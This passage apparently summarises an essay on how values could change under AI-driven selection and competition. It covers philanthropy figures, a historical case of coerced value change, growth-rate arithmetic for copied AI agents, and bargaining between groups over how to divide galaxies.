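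The evidence in the essay is about human beings. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that yield. This is weak evidence against the hope that people will become generous once they are rich enough. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, under heavy pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice, so outside pressure can evidently produce sincere conviction over time.

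We can't infer from either example how artificial minds would acquire or lose values. But selection among them could be fast, because copying a program takes much less time than raising a child. If one kind of agent began as 1 per cent of a population and doubled in each period, while the rest grew by 5 per cent, it would pass half in the eighth period. If it grew by 10 per cent instead of doubling, it would pass half in the ninety-ninth. Whether anything like this happens will depend on who controls the copying.

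Forethought also warns against extending past trends. Liberal values may have spread because societies that held them did better economically. Employers and governments have often had to offer people better terms because they needed their work, which may be one reason competition favoured fair treatment. Human labour may have no economic value once machines can do all of it, and that reason would then disappear.

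The essay treats bargaining as more promising than agreement. Groups that value different things can sometimes each get nearly everything they want. If most people wanted a comfortable version of ordinary life and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies within reach. Threats, or the concentration of power in a few hands, could ruin such arrangements. In Case D, the growing communities might agree to expand only into empty land and leave their neighbours alone. If bargaining power depends on population, timing would matter a good deal. With the growth rates in the first example, the slower communities still make up 90% of the population after 50 periods and could insist on such terms. After 198 periods they make up 1%, and the others have little reason to offer them such terms.
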